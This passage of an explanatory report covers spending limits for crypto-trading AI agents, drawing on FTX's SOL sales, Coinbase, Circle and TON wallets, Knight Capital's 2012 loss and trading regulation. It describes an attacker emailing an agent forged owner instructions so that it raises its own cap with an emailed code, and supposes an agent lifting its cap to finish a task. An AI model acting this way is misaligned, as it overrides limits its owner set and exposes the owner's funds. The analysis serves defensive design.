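The weekly cap mattered less for SOL than a lockup did. By March 2024 the estate was offering 41 million SOL that it could not yet trade freely, because they were due to unlock in stages over several years. The Block's *FTX estate's $7.5 billion sale of locked solana attracts strong interest* (2024) put their quoted value at $7.5 billion. The estate sold the tokens still locked, so buyers paid immediately but had to wait to receive them. One buyer, Neptune Digital, would receive a fifth of its tokens in March 2025 and the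 rest gradually until January 2028, according to CoinMarketCap's *FTX bankruptcy estate to sell 41 million Solana tokens for $7.5 billion*.

The estate sold 25 to 30 million of its 41 million SOL tokens at $64 each, for a total of $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion. The terms were confidential, so these figures come from unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *FTX Offloads Giant Solana Pile in Sale Drawing Galaxy, Pantera* (2024). SOL was trading at about $172 when the report appeared on 5 April, so the discount was about 63 per cent. Bloomberg's figure for the whole holding, $2.6 billion, is far below The Block's $7.5 billion because it uses the $64 sale price.

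By then, the 13 September order would have allowed sales of somewhat under $3 billion in total. The SOL deals could therefore have complied if the payments were spread over many weeks, but $1.9 billion in one week would have been 19 times the weekly limit. The press reports don't explain how the estate reconciled the sale with the limit.

Creditors objected to the price and to who was buying. The estate's adviser, Galaxy Asset Management, was a registered investment adviser, and Davis Polk's *Galaxy Digital engaged to manage and monetize FTX digital asset holdings* describes Galaxy's appointment as one of the first of its kind. A sister company, Galaxy Trading, then set up a $620 million fund to buy the SOL, with a 1 per cent management fee, according to The Block's *FTX estate sells $1.9 billion worth of locked-up SOL*. At $64 a token, that fund could have bought 9.7 million SOL, about a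 third of the sale. Fortune's *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount* (2024) reports an X user's complaint to FTX's creditors that Galaxy was selling to itself at almost 75 per cent off.

Galaxy had a conflict of interest, since one part of it was supposed to get a high price and another gained from a low one. There was some protection against this, as Neptune, an unrelated buyer, also paid $64. Two buyers also told The Block that their allocations through Galaxy Trading had shrunk by 13 per cent at closing, and a source said this was because the estate had the final say. That would be a check on who got the tokens, though not necessarily on the price.

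The estate got a higher price for locked SOL in a second sale soon afterwards. The Block's *FTX estate wraps up second tranche of locked Solana sales* reports that the estate auctioned 1.8 million tokens late in April, and that bids of $95 to $110 succeeded. Those prices were only 15 to 26 per cent below the market. At $95, the first sale would have raised an extra $775 million to $930 million, but the second lot was less than a tenth the size of the first, and the estate might have found few buyers at $95 for 25 million tokens. The market price had also risen quickly while the first deals were under way, so the discount may have been smaller when the parties agreed on the price. If they settled on $64 when SOL traded at $100, for instance, the discount was 36 per cent.

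### Waiting or selling

For most of this period, the estate gained by waiting to sell. In August 2023 all its SOL had a quoted value of $1.16 billion. Seven months later the managers got more than that for part of it, even at a 63 per cent discount. They could not have counted on this, because SOL had traded at $16 on the day of the bankruptcy and could have fallen back.

In April 2024 the estate could have kept the locked tokens and sold them as they unlocked. On Neptune's schedule the average wait was about two years. For a seller who required a 10 per cent annual return, waiting would have been better if the tokens eventually sold for more than $77 on average, 55 per cent below the market price at the time. At a required return of 30 per cent, the threshold was $108. On price alone, waiting looks attractive unless a fall of more than half seemed likely.

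The managers had other reasons to sell. In September 2023 CryptoSlate put FTX's assets at about $7 billion and its debts at about $8.7 billion. At $64 each, the 41 million locked SOL came to $2.6 billion. That was at least $1.4 billion above the earlier value of the SOL, enough to close most of the gap. The debts were fixed in dollars, so a crash in SOL could have reopened the gap. Keeping the estate running until 2028 would also have meant years of legal fees and a longer wait for creditors.

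Many customers were angry instead about Judge Dorsey's ruling that each claim was worth what the customer's assets were worth on the day of the bankruptcy. Someone with 100 SOL on the exchange had a claim for about $1,600, while the estate could sell the same number of locked tokens for $6,400 and the market price was $17,200. Even a sale at the full market price would not have restored that customer's coins. The discount left less for creditors as a group, but the rule on claims caused most of an individual SOL holder's shortfall.

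### What an agent's operator could copy

For an operator of AI agents, the most useful feature of the order is that the managers couldn't raise their own limits. A temporary increase lasted one week and needed written consent from committees whose members stood to lose from a bad sale. The committees also received reports and advance notice, which they could examine before they agreed. By contrast, the fund manager Shaw could sell ai16z's tokens whenever he judged there was an emergency.

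The order is a weaker model for deciding when an agent has earned more authority. According to Binance, the limit doubled simply because the first period had ended, and a few days of sales are little evidence of anyone's judgement. The order also applied its notice rule to bitcoin and ether, two of the easiest coins to sell, but set no separate weekly cap for thinly traded tokens. An agent would need a cap for each token, based on how much that token's market could absorb.

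FTX's managers could use their judgement to fill such gaps. They had legal duties to creditors and answered to a judge. They were allowed to sell $100 million a week but didn't have to, and could decline to sell MAPS when it had almost no buyers. The agents in DX Terminal Pro sometimes treated a permitted maximum as a target, and no court can punish an agent for doing so. Software that the agent can't change therefore has to enforce the cap before each trade. A small operator has no creditors' committee, but can give a second person sole control of the key that raises the cap.

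## Spending limits in wallets built for AI agents

Most operators can't write their own contracts to limit their agents, as DXRG did for DX Terminal Pro, but several companies now offer wallets that restrict what an AI agent can spend. Coinbase and Circle, the issuer of the dollar-backed token USDC, check an agent's requests on their own systems. TON, a blockchain with close ties to the messaging app Telegram, has a design that gives the owner and the agent separate keys to one smart contract.

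### What the makers cap

Coinbase has two main products for agents. Coinbase for Agents connects an agent to its owner's ordinary exchange account, where it can trade more than 900 pairs of assets, according to Coinbase. The Agentic Wallet is a separate wallet that mainly holds USDC. In one version, described in Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, the agent can send USDC and swap it for other tokens on the Base blockchain. In a more restricted version, the agent can pay only for online services that charge per request, and only the owner can send money elsewhere.

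Circle's *Custom policies* and TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* set out the other two designs. In late 2026 the products compared as follows:

| Product | What it caps | Who enforces this | Who can change it | How the owner withdraws authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase for Agents | Dollar value of each order, and of all orders in any 24 hours | Coinbase's servers | The owner, in the account settings | Revoke the agent's connection |
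| Coinbase Agentic Wallet | Spending per transaction and per session | Coinbase's systems, where the keys stay | The owner, in the wallet app | Move the money out |
| Circle | USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC, per transaction, day, week and month | Circle, when it receives a request | Whoever enters a code that Circle emails to the owner | Log the agent out |
| TON | Nothing within the agent's own wallet | The contract, which keeps the two keys separate | The owner, by adding or withdrawing money | Replace the agent's key or set it to zero |

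The defaults matter because an owner may never change them. If the owner sets nothing, Circle applies a limit of 100 USDC a month, while Coinbase for Agents applies no cap.

Coinbase for Agents also protects every owner by giving the agent no tool for withdrawing crypto or cash. The one exception is a payment of up to 5 USDC to an approved seller of data. But the caps don't apply to some trades, including those that close a position. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, so an order to buy at whatever price is available can cost more than the estimate. The owner can prevent this by telling the agent to specify how many dollars to spend instead of how many tokens to buy.

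On TON, an agent with an active key controls everything in its wallet. TON therefore tells owners to deposit only what they can risk, but strangers can add to the balance, as they did with Lobstar Wilde. The owner can take the money back without a company's help. TON called the wallet contracts a developer preview, warned that nobody had audited them and recommended a test network for experiments.

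### One purchase, three checks

The first check on an agent's purchase is a spending cap. Coinbase's *EVM Policies*, a set of sample rules for developers who build wallets on Coinbase's systems, includes a rule that accepts transactions worth up to $100. If an agent reads a post praising a new token and decides to buy some with USDC, this rule would allow a $90 purchase and block a $900 one, regardless of whether the token is worth buying.

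The second check is an allowlist of contracts. The agent buys through an exchange's contract, so the purchase passes this check too if the owner has listed that contract. If the post had persuaded the agent to pay a stranger or use a fake exchange, the allowlist would have blocked the transaction.

A list of contracts that an agent may call doesn't necessarily limit which tokens it may buy. To let an agent make swaps, Circle tells the owner to list Circle's swap contract and the token the agent is selling. The token it is buying doesn't have to be listed, so the agent could buy an unlisted token that Circle's swap service handles and be unable to sell it until the owner added it to the list.

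The third check is an approval request. The wallet maker Cobo lets owners write rules that allow an operation, deny it, or hold it and notify the owner. If the owner has asked to see every first purchase of a token, the $90 order waits for a decision. To decide, the owner needs facts such as how much the tokens would fetch if the agent sold them straight back. The agent's explanation is poor evidence, since it may only repeat the post. The price can change while the order waits, so the wallet should get a new quote after the owner approves.

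Here is how the three checks handle some variations:

| What the agent tries to do | $100 cap per transaction | Allowlist with one exchange | Approval for new tokens and recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $90 of a new token | Passes | Passes | Waits for the owner |
| Buy $900 of a new token | Stopped | Passes | Waits for the owner |
| Send $90 to a stranger | Passes | Stopped | Waits for the owner |
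| Buy $90 of a familiar token 20 times | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the last case, the agent spends $1,800 without triggering any of the checks. A cap on total daily spending would stop this, and both Circle and Cobo offer one.

Owners can also combine sound rules in a way that allows transactions they meant to block. According to Coinbase's *Policy Engine*, a transaction in the company's system for developers must meet every condition within a rule, but it needs to match only one "accept" rule. Suppose a developer writes the $100 cap as one accept rule and the allowlist as another. The agent can then send $90 to a stranger under the first rule, and $50,000 to a listed exchange under the second. Putting both conditions in the same rule blocks both transactions.

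Rules that reject transactions can fail too. According to a newer guide from Coinbase, an accept rule for a whole project can override a reject rule on a single account, so blocking a thief's address on one account may have no effect. The guide also contradicts the older reference page about which rule takes precedence, so developers should test their rules before funding the wallet.

Some approval requests come from the language model rather than the wallet. When Coinbase tested its trading service, Claude previewed the order in the chat and requested confirmation, while ChatGPT placed the order immediately. Coinbase's caps apply with either model, but an owner who relies on the model for confirmation requests may lose that check by switching models.

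### Three hundred tokens and no reliable prices

Suppose the wallet holds 5,000 USDC and 300 thinly traded tokens, each with a quoted value of $1,000. Circle's caps cover USDC and EURC, so they limit what the agent can do with the $5,000 but not with the tokens, quoted at $300,000 in total. Such a cap would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde from sending away its LOBSTAR.

The contract allowlist has to protect the other tokens. It works well for tokens the owner leaves off, because the agent can't call their contracts, and a suspicious token sent as a gift stays in the wallet. But before the agent can sell a token, the owner has to list its contract, because the agent must first give the exchange an allowance (permission to take tokens from the wallet).

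Listing a token in this wallet gives the agent much more power than it needs to sell the token. According to Circle, the agent can then grant an allowance to any spender unless a recipient rule prevents it, and those rules check the spender only for USDC and EURC. An attacker who deceived the agent could get an allowance for the owner's whole holding of a listed memecoin and use it to take the tokens.

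Circle keeps a separate list for each blockchain. To add an address, the owner has to reset the rules for that blockchain and re-enter every rule they want to keep. Adding a 301st token therefore means supplying the other 300 addresses again and confirming the new list with an emailed code. Until the owner finishes, the agent may be able to call any contract on that blockchain, so it is safer to stop the agent before resetting the rules.

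A dollar cap that covers every token avoids some of this work but depends on token prices. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* can limit the total market value of the assets that a transaction moves or exposes to someone else. If someone has pushed up the price of a thinly traded token, the cap may block a harmless sale. After a crash like LOBSTAR's, the same cap lets the agent move many more tokens.

Some tokens have no usable price. A program that values them at zero will let the agent send any number of them. It is safer to refuse an order that can't be valued, as Coinbase for Agents does when the owner has set a limit. This would prevent the owner of 300 obscure tokens from selling many of them, but most would probably not be on the exchange anyway.

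The 24-hour limit in Coinbase for Agents does suit a large portfolio because it applies to all orders together, so a fault that affects every token can't use up 300 separate limits. With a cap of $10,000 a day, an agent would need 30 days to sell $300,000 of tokens, assuming their prices held and the exchange listed them.

On TON, the agent could send away all 300 kinds of token at once. The owner could divide them among ten wallets, each with its own key, so that a thief who stole one key could take only 30 kinds. This helps little if the agent keeps all ten keys on one computer. TON's instructions have the agent store its private key in a local configuration file, so a thief who broke into the computer might find all ten.

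The payments company Ripple has a better default for donated tokens in its custody service. Wallets can only receive assets at first, and the owner must write a separate limit for each asset before anyone can send it, according to Ripple's *Configure policies*. An owner with 300 different tokens would have to write 300 limits to use them all, which is tedious, but any token the owner forgets to write a limit for stays in the wallet.

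Asking a person to approve every trade is impractical for a portfolio like this. If the agent trades each token once a day, it sends 300 requests, and an owner who spends 20 seconds on each needs 100 minutes. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an owner who catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones will still approve about one a month. If boredom reduces the catch rate to 50 per cent, this rises to about one a week. It would be better to ask only about new tokens, new recipients and unusually large sales, and rely on fixed caps for the rest.

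### Whoever reads the email can raise the cap

A spending cap does little to restrain an agent that can raise it. Circle emails the owner a code to confirm a change, and some owners let their agents read their email. Circle now warns: "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account." Anyone who can read the inbox can log in to the wallet and change its spending policies.

In May 2026, Circle put this more mildly in its login instructions, noting only that an agent with access to the inbox could log in for its owner and perform all wallet operations. Logins lasted 7 days then and now last 28, so the owner has to log in less often but an intruder has more time.

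An attacker could email the agent instructions that appear to come from its owner. The agent would then ask Circle to raise the cap, find the code in the same inbox, enter it and send the money. Circle would receive a valid code and couldn't tell that the owner had never seen it.

An agent that can raise its own spending cap might do so even without an attacker. If its owner tells it to sell a holding by Friday and the cap makes that impossible, the agent might raise the cap to finish the task, even though the owner set the cap to prevent a sale of that size.

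Coinbase's instructions are less cautious. For the version of the Agentic Wallet that can send money and trade, *Authenticate Wallet* says that an agent with access to the user's email can read the login code directly, and otherwise should ask the user for it. For the version that only pays for services, *Show Wallet App* says that agents cannot change the limits, which the owner sets in the wallet app. But the owner signs in to that app with an emailed code too, so an agent that can read the inbox and use a web browser could probably sign in as the owner.

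An agent with access to the inbox can also log itself in repeatedly, which could weaken a per-session cap without changing it. Coinbase's *FAQ* gives example limits of $0.05 per payment and $5 per session. If every login starts a new session, an agent that logs in ten times a day can spend $50 a day.

The simplest protection is to have codes sent to an email account that the agent has never been able to open, and to have a person type in each one. The owner also has to read what each code is for, because an agent could request a higher cap and then ask the owner for the "login code". Developers who use Coinbase's policy system can give the agent an API key without permission to modify policies. On TON, only the owner's wallet can replace the agent's key, so the agent should not have access to a browser where that wallet is unlocked.

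Lowering a cap should be quick, since the owner may need to do it in an emergency. With Coinbase for Agents, the owner can stop all new orders by setting the limit to zero. Raising a cap is rarely as urgent, so an operator can make increases wait a day.

### Stopping the agent and undoing the damage

To remove an agent's access to a Coinbase account, the owner has to revoke it in the account settings. Coinbase warns that clearing a chat or deleting the agent's instructions leaves the connection in place. For Coinbase wallets that run through Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the user can use a dashboard to revoke an agent's permission to sign transactions.

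Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that crypto can make an agent's mistakes and crimes unusually hard to stop. A bank can freeze an account and often reverse a payment, but generally nobody can do either on a public blockchain. A smart contract can also keep running after the agent that created it has stopped.

The main example is an agent told to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. It publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. The operator switches the agent off, but the contract stays on the ledger and can keep taking money from new victims. If the agent uses an anonymous address and runs on a decentralised network, investigators may also be unable to find the agent or shut it down.

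Marino and Juels also cite Lobstar Wilde, but they get the token wrong, saying the agent sent SOL and moved its price by 32 per cent. The mistake doesn't weaken their argument, which depends on how blockchains work and not on this case.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) disputes a related claim, that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. It distinguishes an agent's ability to make its own decisions from its ability to resist people who try to stop it, and argues that a wallet provides neither. A wallet lets the agent pay without a person approving each payment, which the paper calls automation, and ordinary financial systems can offer that too. The operator can still shut down the servers that the agent runs on.

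The two positions are closer than they look. Juels co-edited the 2026 survey, which also lists unstoppable agents among the dangers researchers should study. The survey's reply is about whether people can stop an agent's next action, while much of the earlier paper is about actions the agent has already taken.

Allen and colleagues are right about most agents that use the products described here. An operator who controls the servers and notices the problem can stop the agent from trading by switching them off. Coinbase and Circle can also refuse the agent's next request. On TON, a thief who has copied the agent's key can keep using it after the servers stop, until the owner replaces it.

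Marino and Juels are right about what the agent did before it stopped. Its transfers are final, and an allowance it granted can cause new losses afterward. According to Circle, its policies don't cancel existing allowances, and a spender can use one without going through Circle. An owner could log the agent out in the afternoon and lose tokens that night because of an allowance it granted in the morning. To prevent this, the owner has to cancel the allowances as well.

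Their argument also holds when no operator can or will act. Nobody administered Grok's wallet, so no owner could revoke its authority. Marino and Juels report that developers can run agents built with the elizaOS software on a decentralised network, where switching off one computer may not stop them. But they accept that control is still possible in some places. An exchange can refuse to convert stolen crypto into ordinary money, and the issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can freeze them.

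Their proposed remedies include spending limits and wallets that need a person's signature as well as the agent's. They also want researchers to study how agents might deceive people into approving requests without proper checks. These measures matter even to an operator who can shut down the servers at any time, because someone has to notice the problem first. If the operator takes an hour to notice, the agent can lose everything its limits allow it to spend in that hour.

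## Knight Capital and the rules for trading algorithms

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million. The program followed fixed rules and did not use a language model. Knight had compliance staff, position limits and a legal duty to check its orders, but the limits failed. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), old code on one server caused the faulty trading. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

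### The eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

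In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

Starting at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

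When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion.

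The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order would probably not have stopped them. SMARS had a price limit, similar in purpose to a slippage limit, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No software blocked new orders when the account passed that limit. At the average pace of the next 45 minutes, the account would have passed it within a second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff made things worse in one attempted repair by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began running Power Peg too.

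| When | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved Power Peg's counter | A new test of the old code |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed one server | A check by a second person |
| 8:01 to 9:30, 1 August | Staff overlooked 97 error emails | An alert that somebody had to answer |
| From 9:30 | A server repeated orders that were already full | A comparison of orders entering and leaving the router |
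| Soon afterwards | The account passed its $2 million limit | A firm-wide limit that blocked new orders |
| Until about 10:15 | Staff tried repairs while trading continued | A rule on when to disconnect the router |

Knight's gradual installation resembled staged authority but did little to limit the money at risk, because the orders that triggered the fault first arrived on 1 August, when all eight servers were in use. If Knight had accepted only ten of the new orders at first and compared what entered the router with what left it, Power Peg would have had about a twentieth as many orders to repeat.

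Knight had also learned too little from an earlier mistake. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but didn't broadly review whether its other systems could send bad orders.

Knight's loss in August was about 7 per cent of the value of its unwanted positions. It was trading listed shares, which usually have many buyers and sellers. Even so, in 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10 per cent. In a thinly traded token, an agent's mistaken orders could move the price much further.

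### Checks before an order reaches the market

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers and dealers with direct access to the market to have controls that are "reasonably designed" to stop certain orders before they get there:

- Orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit.
- Orders that exceed set limits on price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period.
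- Orders that appear to be duplicates.
- Orders that would break other regulatory requirements.

The broker chooses the amounts. It must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule covers orders from customers who trade directly through the broker's market access, so the broker has to check orders from a customer's AI agent as it would those from any other trading program.

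According to National Law Review, SEC staff said a broker could hand control of specific regulatory checks only to a customer that was itself a broker-dealer, was better placed to carry them out and was not trading for its own account.

The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year before the failure. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it, after a review that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, under 3 per cent of what the firm had already lost. It was the first enforcement action under the rule.

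### The EU's preset limits

The EU's rules for trading algorithms are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms and covers their algorithms from the first tests to an emergency stop.

A firm must test an algorithm away from its live trading systems. Once a year, it must also test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the algorithm's launch and any substantial update. The firm must record each important change, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. Bankr's developers lost a safety block when they rewrote their agent, and they might have noticed the omission if someone had reviewed such a record.

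**Controlled deployment.** Before launch, the firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades; the price, value and number of its orders; the size of its positions; and the number of trading venues it uses. For a crypto agent, similar limits might be five tokens, 20 orders a day of up to $100 each, $500 in any one token, and one exchange. The agent could then spend at most $2,000 on its first day and could never have more than $2,500 invested at once.

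The regulation's preamble calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage, even if the algorithm has worked well on another venue. An agent with a good record in bitcoin would therefore start again with small limits when it moved to a new market. The article on deployment doesn't specify when a firm may raise the limits or what record the algorithm needs first.

**Real-time monitoring.** The preamble also calls for alerts when trading looks disorderly or breaches a limit. The firm should generate these alerts as close to instantly as technology allows and act on them as soon as possible. Knight's 97 emails went out promptly, but nobody was responsible for acting on them.

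**Cancelling all orders.** A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue, and to identify which algorithm sent each one. This "kill functionality" can't undo a completed trade. It would also do little in a liquidity pool, where a swap usually goes through within seconds. A crypto agent's operator would need to stop the agent from signing new transactions and cancel any allowances it had granted.

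A firm that buys its software from someone else stays fully responsible for these duties under the regulation, so an investment firm whose agent ran on another company's language model would have to answer for the agent's trading. The testing rules exempt algorithms used only to choose what to buy or sell, with people placing the orders by hand. An agent with authority only to propose trades could qualify.

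The UK has kept its own version of the regulation, according to *MiFID RTS 6* in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) Handbook. The Handbook's *Resilience of Trading Systems* shows that the UK chapter on testing and deployment was last updated on 23 October 2025. The EU and the UK can now amend their versions separately, so a firm that trades in both places has to check the current wording of each.

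### Which agents the rules cover

The European rules still apply when a trading firm uses AI. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator published a briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors (ESMA, 2026). It also discusses AI because so many trading firms use it. The law firm Macfarlanes reports that ESMA's examples of algorithmic trading include strategies driven by machine learning, and that a system can still count as algorithmic trading when a person is involved. The briefing isn't binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

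Whether the rules apply depends more on the asset and who is trading it. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, the text of the US rule, defines market access as access to trading in securities on an exchange or an alternative trading system. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in "financial instruments", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). If the SEC staff are right that typical memecoins aren't securities, the US rule doesn't cover them.

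The table shows how the definitions apply to several kinds of agent. It assumes that the memecoins are neither securities nor financial instruments:

| What the agent does | US market access rule | EU standard |
|---|---|---|
| Trades its owner's memecoins in a liquidity pool | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Trades memecoins for a company's clients | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Trades its owner's shares through a broker | Applies to a broker with market access | Applies to a firm that gives the owner direct electronic access |
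| Trades shares for an investment firm or broker-dealer | Applies to a broker-dealer with market access | Applies to the investment firm |

A token representing a company's shares could change the first two answers. If the agent trades the token through a broker, the broker's duties might apply. If the agent trades it in a pool, lawyers would first have to decide whether the pool counts as an exchange or trading system and whether anyone involved is acting as a broker.

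Other laws can still apply to the agents in the first two rows, including those on fraud, contracts and the licensing of financial firms. The investors who sued over ai16z accused its founder of deceptive marketing, a claim that didn't depend on any rule about trading algorithms. But investors usually bring such cases after losing money, whereas the market access rule requires checks before an order reaches the market.

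### The AI AGENT Act

A US bill would create duties for some AI agents, though it is about large online platforms, not trading. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). It was still in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it.

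The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, covers agents that a user authorises in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The agent must deal with an online platform that has more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Personal finance services can count, so a large enough crypto exchange might qualify. A liquidity pool with no company behind it would be hard to fit into the definition.

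The draft requires the agent's authority to be limited but sets no dollar cap. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could set narrower limits for particular commercial uses, taking financial security into account. The agent would have to act with ordinary prudence, follow its user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, and keep records the user could see. It couldn't pass its authority to another AI system without the user's specific permission. No contract could waive these duties.

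The draft would require companies that offer such agents, and people who run one only for themselves, to register with the FTC. Nik Pash might have needed to register Lobstar Wilde, for example, because it posted on X. The draft's duties cover a user's "financial accounts", but its definitions don't make clear whether that includes a crypto wallet.

The FTC would also have to ensure that users could easily withdraw an agent's authority and that platforms promptly learned of the withdrawal. This works when a platform can refuse the agent's next request, but not when the agent signs transactions with its own key.

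Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't settle how users, sellers, platforms and agent providers divide the losses from an agent's mistake, or when an agent can legally bind its user. Someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" may get a far more expensive booking than expected. Similarly, an agent told to "sell my small tokens" could follow the instruction and sell them for half their quoted value.

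The owner might argue that a prudent person would have checked the price first. But the draft holds a provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, and one bad trade might not count as one. For now, much depends on contracts, and the law firm advises companies to cover security, record-keeping, notice of incidents and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. An operator who builds an agent from free software may have no supplier to share the loss with.

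Warner has also urged the US Treasury to develop rules for AI agents in finance that allow innovation while protecting consumers, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

### Should crypto agents face the same rules?

One reason to extend the trading rules to crypto agents is that self-interest didn't protect Knight. The firm was risking its own money and employed specialists, yet it still left large gaps in its controls. A person who sets up a crypto agent in an afternoon is likely to leave more gaps. Pre-trade checks also matter more in crypto because mistakes are harder to undo.

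Knight's orders also harmed some other investors by moving share prices, though others got better prices than they otherwise would have. An agent trading a thinly traded token can similarly move the price for everyone else who holds it. When a company runs agents for clients, the clients may be unable to see whether it tests updates or enforces its limits, and a rule could require it to do both.

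Knight's failure is a good reason to require controls that outsiders can test, such as a cap that blocks a trial order. A detailed rule was in force and the compliance department thought the firm was following it, but the firm still lost $460 million. Regulators could likewise produce a lot of paperwork in crypto without making any agent safer. The case is a weaker argument against having rules, because the SEC found that Knight lacked controls the rule required.

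Cost is a more serious objection for small operators. If compliance cost $20,000 a year, that would be 0.02 per cent of a $100 million fund, but 40 per cent of the $50,000 that Pash gave Lobstar Wilde. Some requirements in the EU standard depend on the firm's size and complexity. Lawmakers could go further and exempt people who trade only their own money, or let them rely on default caps built into a wallet. A wallet maker can spread the cost of these caps over all its customers.

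Jurisdiction is harder to solve. An operator might live in New Zealand, rent a model from a US company and trade in a pool that runs on computers around the world. A country can require companies that serve its residents to follow its rules, but an operator can switch to a service elsewhere. If a strict rule drove careful companies out of the market, owners could have fewer protections than before.

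The greatest obstacle to copying the US rule is that no broker stands between an agent and a liquidity pool. The rule works because a broker can refuse a customer's order before it reaches the exchange, whereas a pool accepts a valid transaction from anyone. The pool could limit the size of each trade, but an agent could split a trade among several addresses, and its signatures would be indistinguishable from a person's. Regulators could put the broker's duty on the agent's operator instead, but they would have to find the operator, probably after the loss.

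Many agents do have an intermediary, however. Coinbase and Circle check agents' requests before signing, and Bankr's agent carries out its customers' orders. These companies could enforce a total limit, block duplicate orders and test updates without changing the blockchain. The case for regulation is strongest for them, because they handle other people's money and can already refuse a trade. A duty to apply these controls could have protected Grok's wallet, which had no administrator to set a cap. It would not have helped Lobstar Wilde if the agent signed with its own key, though in that case most of the money at risk belonged to the man who had given it the key.

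## How far staged limits bound losses

Knight's faulty program lost an average of about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. A limit that blocked orders would have reduced the loss per minute, and a rule on when to disconnect the router would have ended the losses sooner. Likewise, if an AI agent can lose at most c dollars per period and its operator stops it within d periods of the first bad action, its total loss is at most c·d. With a cap of $500 a day and an operator who takes up to three days to stop the agent, the maximum loss is $1,500.

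A daily cap that resets at midnight raises this bound to c·(d + 1). With a $500 cap, the agent can spend $500 just before midnight and $500 just after, so an operator who responds within an hour can still lose $1,000. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period, like the one in Coinbase for Agents, avoids the extra day.

As staged authority raises c, the bound rises with it. If the $500 cap doubles every week, a failure that begins and ends in the fifth week can cost $24,000, and one in the tenth week can cost $768,000. Raising limits gradually therefore doesn't reduce the most an agent can eventually lose. It helps only if the failure shows up while the cap is still small. An operator could keep the bound constant by halving the response time whenever the cap doubled, but nobody can interrupt a single transaction, so the loss can always reach the cap per transaction.

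### What the cap has to cover

The bound holds only if the cap covers every way that value can leave the wallet. Circle's caps, for example, don't cover memecoins or old allowances. A filter on individual trades can't replace a cap. Romandini and colleagues describe a component of the Eliza software that scores each proposed transaction on the token's performance and market conditions, and blocks those that score below a chosen threshold. This may prevent some bad trades, but it doesn't limit how many others pass, so it doesn't limit the total loss.

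The cap also has to count realisable value, which is what the owner could get by selling the whole wallet. Suppose an agent's wallet holds 10 million tokens, and the token's pool holds another 10 million tokens and $100,000. A thief tricks the agent into sending 500,000 tokens, quoted at $5,000, and sells them into the pool for $4,762. The wallet's realisable value falls by the same $4,762, from $50,000 to $45,238, because the owner would have to sell into the same pool and can't get the dollars the thief has taken out. The wallet's quoted value falls by $13,832, because the thief's sale also lowers the price of the remaining tokens, so a $5,000 cap would seem to have failed if losses were measured that way.

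If the agent can raise the cap, c is the largest number that the settings accept, whatever the owner typed in.

Operators tend to know c better than d. They can measure d with a drill in which they send a harmless order that breaks a rule and time how long it takes someone to stop the agent. If nobody responds, as happened with Knight's 97 emails, only the wallet's balance limits the loss.

### What 100 clean trades prove

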